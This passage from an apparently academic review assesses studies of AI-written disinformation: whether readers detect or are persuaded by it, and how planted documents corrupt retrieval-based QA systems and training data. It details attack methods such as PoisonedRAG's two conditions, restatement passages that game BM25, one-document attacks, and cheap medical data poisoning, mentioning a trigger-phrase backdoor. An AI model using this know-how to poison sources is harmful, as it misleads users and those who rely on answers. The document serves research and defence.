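Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, go further, arguing that computing power has replaced human labour as the main constraint on campaigns. AI agents could run accounts and adjust messages to people's responses, which would make distribution cheaper too. This is the most serious challenge to Simon and colleagues' position, but the working system that Loth and colleagues cite was built to investigate influence operations, not run them. It shows that agents can do some of the necessary analysis, but provides little evidence about whether they can win an audience.

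### Evidence that would decide between them

Counts of articles can't settle the dispute, since both sides expect them to rise. A better test would follow the audiences of many propaganda sites, some of which adopt an LLM while others don't:

effect = (change in audience at adopting sites) − (change in audience at other sites)

If Simon and colleagues are right, the effect should be close to zero once researchers account for spending on promotion. The comparison would need to include languages with few speakers and countries with weak media, where the effect is most likely to appear.

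Researchers could test how much reach matters for chatbots by publishing harmless pages about an invented subject, then asking chatbots about it. They would vary the number of pages and, separately, whether established sites link to them. If ten times as many unlinked pages made no difference to the answers, reach would be the bottleneck for chatbots as well as for human readers. If the number of pages mattered on its own, an attacker could use generated text to gain influence that previously required a following.

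Operators' financial records would also help, because people tend to spend money on whatever they are short of. The Dougan leak contains proof of payment for websites, and his network needs servers to run its models and influencers to spread its stories. A full breakdown of that spending would show whether text or reach was harder for the operators to get.

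## What false articles do to human readers

Suppose a resident of Port Ellery reads the developer's article. She may not notice that an LLM wrote it, she may not notice that it is false, and she may come away believing that the library will close. Studies of generated news often merge these three outcomes, but any of them can occur without the others. For example, an LLM can write accurate news, and a reader can doubt an article and still worry about what it reports.

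A question such as "Is this article real or fake?" is ambiguous, because some participants may take "fake" to mean machine-written and others may take it to mean untrue. Even a clear question about truth doesn't measure whether the article changed anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers have to compare the beliefs of people who read the article with those of people who didn't, or the same people's beliefs before and after reading it.

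### Recognising machine-written text

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) measured judgments of source and truth on separate scales. Participants read short news texts on a website and moved three sliders for each: one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", one from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", and one for how familiar the topic was. The machine-written texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The study collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people.

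Readers rated the source of each text on a scale from 0 (machine) to 1 (human). The average ratings for human and machine text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant, and the averages for the six models all fell between 0.44 and 0.55. Texts from models with 7 billion parameters were no easier to recognise than texts from GPT-4o, so a propagandist can run a small model on a private server with little added risk that readers will recognise its texts as machine-written.

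However, about 98 percent of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments were divided in the same way, only about 46 of them concerned human writing. The standard error of a difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 46 judgments in one group and 2,272 in the other, the standard error of the difference is 0.15 standard deviations, so the true difference could be as large as a third of a standard deviation. Loth and colleagues chose the unbalanced set because they mainly wanted to compare models, and they acknowledge that a balanced one would support stronger claims.

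They also found that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), whereas political orientation made no significant difference. The imbalance may explain this correlation too. When nearly every text is machine-written, anyone who often answers "machine" will score well, so people familiar with fake news may have been more suspicious rather than better at identifying the source.

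Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a range of 5 to 87 texts per participant and a median of 12, yet 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is an average of about two. This matters most for the finding on fatigue, which is that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". If the totals are right, at most 43 people can have judged 30 or more texts.

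Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) give better evidence on the same point in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They showed 697 people a selection from 220 tweets, half written by Twitter users and half by GPT-3. Half the tweets from each source were true. Participants correctly identified 63 percent of the users' tweets as human but only 37 percent of GPT-3's as machine-written, so they answered "human" 63 percent of the time for both kinds. Clark and colleagues found much the same with longer GPT-3 texts in 2021.

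### Recognising falsehood

Chen and Shu tested whether readers can tell if news is true, although people often cite their experiment as evidence that readers can't spot AI text. They hired ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label news items as "factual" or "nonfactual", going only by their own impression of the text. The human-written items were false stories from PolitiFact, and ChatGPT generated the rest using the methods described earlier.

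| Origin of the false items | Items | Share that the evaluators spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers (PolitiFact) | 100 | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT: paraphrase of a false text | 50 | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT: true text with an error added | 100 | 34.3% |
| ChatGPT: misinformation on a given subject | 100 | 33.2% |
| ChatGPT: false text in a more convincing style | 50 | 24.2% |
| ChatGPT: misinformation of any kind | 100 | 21.8% |
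| ChatGPT: article from a false sentence | 50 | 21.4% |
| ChatGPT: hallucinated news | 100 | 9.6% |

The most informative comparisons hold the content roughly constant. The paraphrases, the rewritten texts and the expanded sentences all came from the PolitiFact falsehoods. Paraphrasing made little difference, and four of the ten evaluators did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Rewriting lowered the success rate of nine evaluators, and expansion lowered it for all ten (p below 0.0001 for both effects). A calm style or the form of a news report therefore seems to make a falsehood harder to spot, while machine authorship alone does not. A competent human editor could perhaps make the same changes, though Chen and Shu didn't test that.

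The score for hallucinated news is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Someone has usually thought a false story worth checking before it reaches PolitiFact, while a hallucinated item may report an unremarkable event with an invented name or date. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether Councillor Harris exists, for example. The low score shows how little readers can verify without outside information, and they would probably score low on human-written stories of the same kind too.

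Ten people are also too few to estimate how the public would do. Their individual success rates on the human-written items ranged from 29 to 56 percent. Each judged 650 items, many times the number at which Loth and colleagues saw accuracy fall. Chen and Shu shuffled the items, so fatigue shouldn't have favoured any one kind, but it may have affected overall accuracy.

The more serious problem is that every item was false. An evaluator who answered "nonfactual" every time would have scored 100 percent. To find out whether readers can tell truth from falsehood, one needs to subtract their false alarms:

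discrimination = P(answers "false" | item is false) − P(answers "false" | item is true)

The experiment shows that people are less likely to call a false item false when it is written in a news-like style, but it can't show whether the style makes them worse at telling true items from false ones. If the evaluators would also have rejected 9.6 percent of true news in the same style, they could not tell hallucinated news from true news at all. If they would have rejected 40 percent of true stories written like the PolitiFact ones, they could barely tell true from false there either, and the large gap in the table would be a difference in how suspicious they were of each style.

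In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted false articles about climate change, gender and vaccines, some written by people and some by AI. They trusted the two kinds about equally, except that they trusted the AI's anti-vaccine articles more. All of the articles were false, so the study has no baseline for how much participants trust accurate reporting on these subjects.

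Spitale and colleagues did include true items, so it is possible to calculate discrimination from their results.

| Author of the tweet | False tweets judged false | True tweets judged false | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 92% | 28% | 64 points |
| GPT-3 | 89% | 16% | 73 points |

The claim in the paper's title that GPT-3 disinforms better than humans rests on the gap between 92 and 89 percent. The difference was larger for true tweets, which participants recognised as true more easily when GPT-3 had written them. Overall, participants were better at telling true from false in GPT-3's tweets, although they could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written.

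The participants did far better than Chen and Shu's evaluators, probably because of what they already knew. Most had a degree, and the tweets covered subjects such as the flat Earth, vaccines and autism, and homeopathy as a cancer treatment. Someone who knows that the Earth is round can tell that a tweet denying it is false without studying its style. Readers rarely have that kind of prior knowledge about a recent news event.

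### Two tests with true and false articles

*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) examines whether familiarity with a country helps readers detect false news about it. GPT-4o produced a false version of each of ten articles from South African news outlets. One of the real articles reported that a provincial police commissioner had accused senior officials of working with a criminal syndicate. GPT-4o kept the accusation and added unnamed insiders who attributed it to a personal vendetta. This is close to the REVISE case in Pan and colleagues' taxonomy.

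The participants, 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries, rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The false articles averaged 3.37 and the true ones 3.27. Schlippe and colleagues report the results as deviations from a perfect rating. On this measure, the South Africans did better than the other participants with true articles and worse with false ones, because they gave both kinds higher ratings on average.

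| Participants | Average rating of true articles | Average rating of false articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 |

The South Africans gave higher ratings to everything, and Schlippe and colleagues also identify this as the likely explanation. Neither group rated the true articles above the false ones. The average deviation across all participants was 52 percent of the maximum, and choosing the middle of the scale for every article would have given a deviation of 50 percent.

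The reasons participants gave for their ratings did not help them much. Those from other countries most often mentioned the quality of the writing, somewhat more often when they were wrong than when they were right. South Africans mentioned their own knowledge of the topic equally often whether they were right or wrong. People who read South African news frequently tended to make fewer errors on true articles and more on false ones, which again suggests that they were more trusting rather than better at telling true articles from false ones.

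The test was hard because most of each false article was accurate, so a reader who recognised the event had some reason to rate the article as true. The sample was small, and two-thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24. Ten stories altered by one model also can't represent false news in general.

*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Pennsylvania State University competition in which 110 students and staff worked with LLMs to create 252 fake news stories. The most persuasive stories won prizes of up to $500. Another 84 people then judged 18 stories each, half of them fake, without using the internet. They recognised about 60 percent of the fakes.

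That figure overstates how well the judges could tell fake stories from real ones, because it leaves out the real stories they called fake. The judges knew that half the game was spotting fakes, and they leaned towards answering "fake". Since they saw equal numbers of real and fake stories, they must have rejected more than about 40 percent of the real ones, so they answered "fake" less than 20 percentage points more often for fake stories than for real ones. The organisers had picked unusual real stories so that the judges wouldn't already know them, and ordinary news would probably have caused fewer false alarms.

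Wang and colleagues also sorted the text-only stories by the technique their creators had used. Readers caught 60 to 71 percent of the stories for most techniques, but only 5 of the 13 that a person had revised by hand, for example by replacing an implausible name. Thirteen stories is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a propagandist with staff to edit a model's output may gain more from the editing than from a more elaborate prompt.

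### What reading does to belief

A reader who can't tell that an article is false may not care about it, or may forget it at once. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports one of the first experiments to go beyond credibility. Three sizes of GPT-2 continued the opening of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Readers found the smallest model's text much less credible than the original, but they rated the two larger models' text about as credible as the original, and in one case more credible.

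Kreps and colleagues then repeated the exercise with stories about immigration from the *Huffington Post*, Fox News and the Associated Press. Democrats and Republicans each found the story that suited their side the most credible, even though the texts didn't name an outlet. But none of the stories, whether generated or original, measurably changed readers' attitudes to immigration.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) obtained a very different result in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They started from six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other topics as style examples, and had it generate three new articles. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the topics and gave their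 opinion on all six. Their answers on the other four served as the control.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share that agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles from the better prompt, best of three | 52.7% |

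Part of the control group agreed without any article, so these figures understate how many of the remaining people an article could move. The usual correction is

persuasion rate = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is agreement among readers and C is agreement in the control group. GPT-3's articles persuaded about 25 percent of the people who would not otherwise have agreed, and the original propaganda about 30 percent.

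Luck probably inflated the score in the last row of the table, because the researchers picked the best of three articles by looking at how respondents had answered. A propagandist would have to choose an article before seeing any results.

Goldstein and colleagues also asked readers what they thought of the articles themselves. Only 38.7 percent found the original propaganda trustworthy, fewer than agreed with its claims, so readers can evidently accept a claim without trusting the article it came from. GPT-3's articles scored at least as well on trustworthiness and similar measures.

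The difference in topics probably explains most of the contrast with Kreps and colleagues. Americans have had years to form a view on immigration, but few will have had one on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, one of the six claims. The measurements also differ. Goldstein and colleagues asked about the exact claim respondents had just read, and some may have reported what the article said without believing it.

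### Belief when the reader knows the source

A later study, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), partly avoided that problem and also varied the byline. The researchers used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. For a second experiment, they had it add invented experts and statistics. Some participants saw the byline "Alex Kennedy" and others saw "ChatGPT", and the instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with statements about the subject in general, such as that lower taxes on companies and high earners would benefit all of society.

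Across the two experiments (1,223 participants), people who had read the misleading article agreed with such statements more than people who hadn't. The differences were roughly 0.45 to 0.85 standard deviations, which is substantial for a few minutes of reading. The byline had no significant effect. Another group first read a warning about the biases and fabrications of AI systems. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

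Recognising machine-written text may therefore protect readers less than the research on it implies. The participants knew who or what had written the article, but it still influenced them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants who read the warning became more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument.

The experiment has limits. Whether tax cuts benefit society is partly a matter of opinion, so agreeing that they do isn't the same as believing a false report. The participants also didn't know of "Alex Kennedy", and a familiar newspaper might have made more difference.

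These experiments used models that are now old. GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 wrote the articles in the tests of belief, and the newest generator in the detection studies by Loth and colleagues and by Schlippe and colleagues is GPT-4o, from 2024. Wack and colleagues' survey, which found DC Weekly's copied and rewritten articles about equally persuasive, used articles from 2023. The models' age may not matter much for credibility, since GPT-2's articles could already match a newspaper's. Whether it matters for persuasion is harder to say. Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to persuade at least as well as GPT-3, and there is no good reason to expect them to do worse.

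More recent work has studied persuasion in conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM then argued for or against it in a chat. The model could increase belief as well as reduce it. This result doesn't apply directly to false news, because a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts and an article can't.

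### Why poor detection is not the same as harm

Every participant in these experiments had a false text put in front of them. Outside the laboratory, the number of people whose belief changes is roughly

number of readers × (A − C)

If an article raised agreement by 19 percentage points, as GPT-3's propaganda did, it would produce about 190 additional believers among 1,000 readers and about four among 20. Detection scores would be the same in both cases. If the readers are mostly from the small partisan or distrustful group that Simon and colleagues describe, many of them already agree, so C is higher and the article can change fewer minds.

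The experiments measured the effect of a single article. Goldstein and colleagues note that a propagandist could surround people with many articles that make the same claim in different words, but whether the effects would add up is unknown. How long they last is also unknown, because the researchers measured belief within minutes of reading. Later experience may correct a false belief, as when a resident who believes that the library is closing sees a few days later that it is open.

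Most participants saw plain text, without the site's name, the page design or a friend's comment above the link. Experiments without these cues probably overstate the influence of an unknown site, because an obscure web address might put off a reader who would have accepted the bare text. They probably understate the influence of a site that imitates a well-known one, because familiar branding, such as the Euronews logo on a fake video, might convince a reader who would otherwise have had doubts.

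Prior belief matters at least as much. Spearing and colleagues chose trickle-down economics because people in a pilot study knew of it but had no firm opinion. The conspiracy experiment used theories that its participants were unsure about. These are sensible ways to study how persuasion works, but they show what an article can do to readers who have not made up their minds. The experiment on immigration is a better guide to entrenched political disputes, and there the articles had no measurable effect. A false report about a small town's library is more like the first two experiments, since most residents will have no prior opinion on how the council voted.

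False articles may also make readers distrust true ones. Wang and colleagues' judges, who knew that some of the stories were fake, rejected many real ones. When Loth and colleagues grouped their participants by how they answered, one of the two groups gave low ratings to nearly everything, whoever had written it. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people judged headlines less accurate when a label said that AI had written them, even if the headlines were true. In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth and colleagues warn that people who are aware of generated text could come to discount authentic reporting as well. This harm has so far been predicted more than measured, because none of these studies followed people's trust in the news over time.

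Such distrust would look like an improvement in a test like Chen and Shu's, where every item is false. A Port Ellery resident who dismisses everything she reads online would get a perfect score on the developer's article. She would also dismiss the council's notice of the library's new opening hours, and arrive to find it shut.

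## How false documents change the answers of a QA system

The developer's article about the Port Ellery library can change a chatbot's answer only if the retriever selects the article and the reader model then relies on it instead of another source, such as the council's notice.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, state both requirements formally. They write D for the corpus, T for a text in it and Q for a question. The retriever turns the question and the text into embeddings, f_Q(Q) and f_T(T), and gives the text a score:

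S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The k texts with the highest scores form the set E(Q; D), and LLM(Q; E(Q; D)) is the answer the model writes from them.

An attacker chooses a question Q and a false answer R, then adds a set of false texts, Γ, to the corpus, which becomes D ∪ Γ. Each false text P should meet two conditions:

Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

Generation: LLM(Q; {P}) = R

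The retrieval condition is met when P is among the k texts the retriever returns. The generation condition is met when the model gives the attacker's answer after reading only P. The generation condition is a simplification, because a model normally reads P alongside other texts, some of which may be true. Zou and colleagues argue that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

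They measure the outcome as the attack success rate, the share of M targeted questions for which the model gives the attacker's answer:

(1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The term 1[…] is 1 when the answer for question i matches the attacker's and 0 otherwise.

The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer for the model to output. Zou and colleagues tested several kinds of text on 100 questions with answers in Wikipedia. They added five texts per question, and the model read the five top-ranked texts.

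| Content of the added texts | Share of retrieved texts that the attacker had added | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Characters tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A passage asserting the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, with one part for each condition | 96% | 97% |

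Texts that met only one condition almost always failed, but a passage can meet both without special tuning for the retriever. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the passages asserting the false answer made up 99 percent of the retrieved texts and succeeded every time.

The 97 percent success rate was striking in 2024, since the corpus held 2,681,468 genuine texts and the attacker did not know which retriever the system used. But the model received only five texts, nearly all of them false, so it rarely had to choose between a false source and a true one. The success rate fell when Zou and colleagues gave it more than five texts.

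The scoring was also generous, because it counted any response that contained the false answer. Checking the responses by hand lowered the rate for GPT-4 from 97 to 92 percent.

### One false document per question

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, from a year earlier, tests an attack with fewer false documents. Pan and colleagues added one generated document per question and gave their reader models 10 or 100 passages, so genuine evidence had more chance to affect the answer.

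The researchers used two sets of questions. One was a random sample of 1,500 from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. The other had 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news from 2020. The Wikipedia corpus contained 21 million passages and the news corpus 3.3 million. For each of the four cases in their taxonomy, they added that case's documents to a clean copy of each corpus. The additions never exceeded about 0.02 percent of the Wikipedia corpus or 0.1 percent of the news corpus.

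Each QA system combined one of two retrievers, BM25 or DPR, with one of two readers, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) or GPT-3.5. FiD is a Seq2Seq model that uses many passages to write one answer. It received 100 passages, while GPT-3.5 received 10 because its input limit allowed no more. The table shows the exact match scores for the systems that used DPR, with the relative change from the clean corpus in brackets.

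| Corpus | FiD, Wikipedia | FiD, news | GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | GPT-3.5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.73 | 23.60 | 37.13 | 20.47 |
| GENREAD (accidental error) | 47.40 (−5%) | 20.14 (−15%) | 35.07 (−6%) | 16.75 (−18%) |
| CTRLGEN (article around a falsehood) | 42.27 (−15%) | 15.65 (−34%) | 30.07 (−19%) | 13.75 (−33%) |
| REVISE (altered real article) | 42.80 (−14%) | 19.30 (−18%) | 27.33 (−26%) | 15.38 (−25%) |
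| REIT (falsehood restated) | 30.53 (−39%) | 11.73 (−50%) | 23.67 (−36%) | 9.32 (−54%) |

The relative change is the fall in the score divided by the clean score. For FiD on Wikipedia questions, REIT gives

(49.73 − 30.53) / 49.73 = 0.39

Out of 1,500 questions, FiD went from 746 correct answers to 458. The largest fall occurred when GPT-3.5 worked with BM25, whose score on the same questions dropped from 28.20 to 3.53:

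(28.20 − 3.53) / 28.20 = 0.87

That system went from 423 correct answers to 53.

Even GENREAD, in which nobody asked the model to write anything false, lowered every score in the table. A well-meaning user who publishes a chatbot's answers can therefore make a QA system worse, though an attacker can do much more damage.

### Why restating the falsehood did most damage

REIT's advantage over the other cases came partly from the retriever and partly from the reader. Pan and colleagues also counted how often the ten highest-ranked passages for a question included at least one generated passage.

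| Case | DPR, Wikipedia | DPR, news | BM25, Wikipedia | BM25, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENREAD | 63% | 25% | 58% | 49% |
| CTRLGEN | 50% | 19% | 29% | 76% |
| REVISE | 67% | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| REIT | 49% | 55% | 97% | 94% |

With BM25, REIT passages reached the top ten for nearly every question. BM25 rewards a passage for repeating the question's words, which is exactly what a list of restatements does. A passage of 100 words has room for about five restatements of 20 words each. If a word from the question appears in all five, the part of the BM25 formula that depends on repetition comes to

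5 / (1.2 + 5) = 0.81

for a passage of average length, compared with 0.45 for a word that appears once. A genuine article may mention the vaccine's minimum effectiveness once and then move on to other matters, so it scores lower on the words that count.

DPR compares meanings, so repetition does less to get a passage retrieved. On Wikipedia questions, it retrieved REIT passages slightly less often than CTRLGEN passages, yet GPT-3.5 lost 36 percent of its correct answers to REIT and only 19 percent to CTRLGEN. Retrieval can't explain that difference, so the reader must have responded more strongly to the REIT passages. Pan and colleagues suggest that the restatements overwhelm the reader with what looks like important evidence. Developers had trained readers to find an answer in plausible passages, not to check whether several similar sentences came from the same source.

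Length alone does not explain why REIT did more damage than CTRLGEN. REIT produced more passages for the Wikipedia questions, but it produced fewer for the news questions, about 3,300 against 3,900, and still did more damage there.

DPR retrieved GENREAD passages for 63 percent of Wikipedia questions, but they did little harm, presumably because many contained the correct answer. REVISE passages were also easy to retrieve because the real article behind each one already matched the question. With GPT-3.5 on Wikipedia, they did more damage than CTRLGEN passages.

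### Why news questions suffered more

In most of the comparisons, the systems lost a larger share of their correct answers on news questions than on Wikipedia questions. Pan and colleagues looked at the 100 passages that DPR returned from each clean corpus and attribute the difference to a shortage of good evidence.

| Evidence in the clean corpus | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an accepted answer in at least one passage | 82.7% | 57.8% |
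| Average number of mentions of the answer | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Average rank of the first passage with the answer | 8.1 | 17.8 |

A false passage on a news question therefore had fewer good passages to compete with. The ranking mattered especially for GPT-3.5, which read only the first ten passages.

With GENREAD, the systems lost about three times as large a share of their correct answers on news as on Wikipedia, even though DPR retrieved GENREAD's passages less often for news. Pan and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had learned more about the subjects covered in Wikipedia, because Wikipedia was prominent in its training data. If so, its accidental errors would be more common on news.

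The systems also hadn't been trained on these news questions. FiD was trained on Natural Questions, and DPR on data that included it. A reader model with low confidence in its answers may be easier to mislead, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the shortage of evidence.

The pattern has exceptions. When GPT-3.5 used BM25, REIT reduced its correct answers by 87 percent on Wikipedia and 74 percent on news. When GPT-3.5 used DPR, REVISE had almost the same relative effect on both. The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in relative or absolute terms. FiD's score under REIT fell by 19.2 points on Wikipedia but by only 11.9 on news, where it had fewer correct answers to lose. News questions were more vulnerable only in the sense that a correct answer was more likely to be lost.

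On news questions, DPR returned a CTRLGEN passage in the top ten only 19 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 lost 33 percent of its correct answers. This can happen only if false passages were retrieved more often for questions that the system would otherwise have answered correctly. A plausible reason is that some questions are easier to match to articles, so the retriever finds both the true article and the false one. If so, averages over all questions understate the risk to the answers that a QA system normally gets right.

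### Why reading more passages did not help

Pan and colleagues varied the number of passages given to the QA system's reader to test whether extra passages dilute a falsehood, as they should if one false passage in ten becomes one in 100. The relative loss hardly changed with more passages, and in some cases it grew.

They point to earlier evidence that reader models rely on a few highly relevant passages, however many they are given. A false passage written for the question is likely to be one of those few, while the passage ranked sixtieth probably has little influence.

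Reading more passages also exposes the reader to more false ones. With DPR, the share of Wikipedia questions with at least one REIT passage rose from 49 percent in the top ten passages to 77 percent in the top 100.

Zou and colleagues found that extra texts did reduce their attack's success, probably because their model began with five texts that were almost all false, so the sixth was often the first genuine one. Pan and colleagues' reader models usually had plenty of genuine passages from the start, and adding more helped little.

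### Targeted questions and real corpora

The tiny share of false passages makes the attack look more efficient than it was. Every question in the test had its own false document, and a retriever ranks passages separately for each question. Millions of passages about football or botany do little to protect a question about a vaccine, because they have little chance of ranking in the top ten. The number of good passages on the same question better indicates how well protected it is.

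For a system in ordinary use, the effect on accuracy also depends on how many of its users' questions an attacker has anticipated. If false documents affect only the questions they target, then roughly

overall loss = share of questions targeted × loss on those questions

In the experiment, the attacker covered every question, and the loss with FiD on Wikipedia was 39 percent. If the attacker had covered one question in every thousand, the overall loss would have been 0.039 percent, too small for most tests to detect.

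The developer in Port Ellery cares about only one question, and a wrong answer to it from the chatbot serves his purpose even if the chatbot's overall accuracy is unchanged. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect an attack on a QA system.

The experiments also gave the attacker the exact wording of the question. A resident might ask whether the library is closing, whether it will be open next year or where she can borrow books after the vote. A false article might match all three questions, but neither Pan and colleagues' main results nor the PoisonedRAG figures show how well an attack written for one wording works on others.

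Both reader models in the 2023 experiment are obsolete. FiD answered from its passages without explaining how it weighed them, and GPT-3.5 was much weaker than current models at comparing sources. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systems built differently might resist false documents better. The 39 and 87 percent figures are therefore not estimates for a chatbot in 2026.

A real attacker has to get the documents into the corpus. Pan and colleagues mention that an attacker could take over expired web addresses that a dataset still lists, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. Publishing on the open web is easy, but a search engine still has to index the page and rank it above established sources.

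### Single-document attacks on newer models

Later researchers have studied attacks that use a single text per question against a more capable reader. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces one such attack, CorruptRAG, and reports that it outperformed existing attacks on several datasets.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its attack with PoisonedRAG, two versions of CorruptRAG and another 2025 attack called AuthChain. Each attack could add only one document per question. Four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered the questions. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models on 100 questions from each dataset. MS MARCO is a set of questions from web searches.

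| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, LLM-written version | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG had succeeded about nine times in ten or more with five texts, but it succeeded far less often with one. The newer attacks made up most of that difference. Qwen3, the newest of the four models, was not consistently harder to mislead than the others.

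Search rank does not explain why ToxicRAG succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG placed a false document first for 90 percent of questions and ToxicRAG for only 47 percent, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. This fits the generation condition, although Lu and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show why a model preferred one claim to another.

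The corpora were very unlike the web. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages along with the 100 false documents, so nearly half of the corpus was false. A third of the HotpotQA corpus was false. The MS MARCO corpus was the most realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages, and ToxicRAG was least successful there.

The MS MARCO result is still worrying. At least one false document reached the retriever's top five results for 66 percent of the questions, and the models gave the attacker's answer to 61 to 63 percent. The retriever seems to have been the main obstacle, because the models nearly always gave the attacker's answer once a false document got past it. Lu and colleagues counted any false document toward the 66 percent, including those written for other questions, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable.

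The ranking of the strongest attacks is uncertain. Each rate comes from one run, and the methods may not have faced the same 100 questions. At a true rate of 80 percent, the standard error with 100 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, while ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack was between 0 and 11 points. The evidence that one document can often mislead a small model is much stronger than the evidence that ToxicRAG is the best way to do it. Models of this size run on ordinary company servers, so the finding has practical importance, but the models behind the leading chatbots are far more capable and may behave differently.

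All these attacks target short factual answers. Wei and colleagues describe more recent attacks meant to shift the viewpoint of an answer or disrupt the model's reasoning about what it retrieved. Their success is harder to measure because there is no single wrong answer to look for.

### False text in the training data

A false document can also influence a model that never retrieves it, if the model was trained on it. This effect is slower, because a new model must first be trained, but it is harder to trace. A chatbot that retrieves the developer's article can link to it, and the site's owner or the search engine can remove the page. An answer based on training data has no such link, and deleting the page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

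In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced some of the text with generated medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001 percent of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

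For vaccine misinformation, 0.001 percent of the 100 billion tokens was one million tokens, or 2,000 articles. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this amount increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7 percent of the answers were harmful with this amount, and that more than 10 percent contained wrong information with ten times as much. Reducing the misinformation tenfold therefore reduced the harm by much less than tenfold.

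As with retrieval, the false articles' share of the whole collection is misleading. The 60 medical topics the researchers considered averaged well over 200,000 mentions each. Two thousand articles amount to roughly 1 percent of that number, which is a thousand times their share of all the tokens. On an obscure topic, the same number of articles could easily outnumber the genuine ones.

Attacking a larger model would still be cheap. Kowatek quotes the researchers' estimate that an attack on a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That covers writing the articles, but not getting them onto pages that developers collect and past the developers' filters. The experiment avoided both steps by editing the dataset directly.

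Alber and colleagues studied false facts, which are contradicted by true statements elsewhere in the training data. Other work on poisoned training data often plants a behaviour that nothing contradicts. For example, Anthropic added documents that paired an unusual trigger phrase with random text, so that a model would produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in its input. The success of this attack is weak evidence about how many false articles it takes to change a model's answers about vaccines.

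### State media in commercial models

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for the same route outside the laboratory by studying news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Such news isn't necessarily false, and people wrote it for human readers, but it resembles a disinformation campaign in that many outlets publish the same wording.

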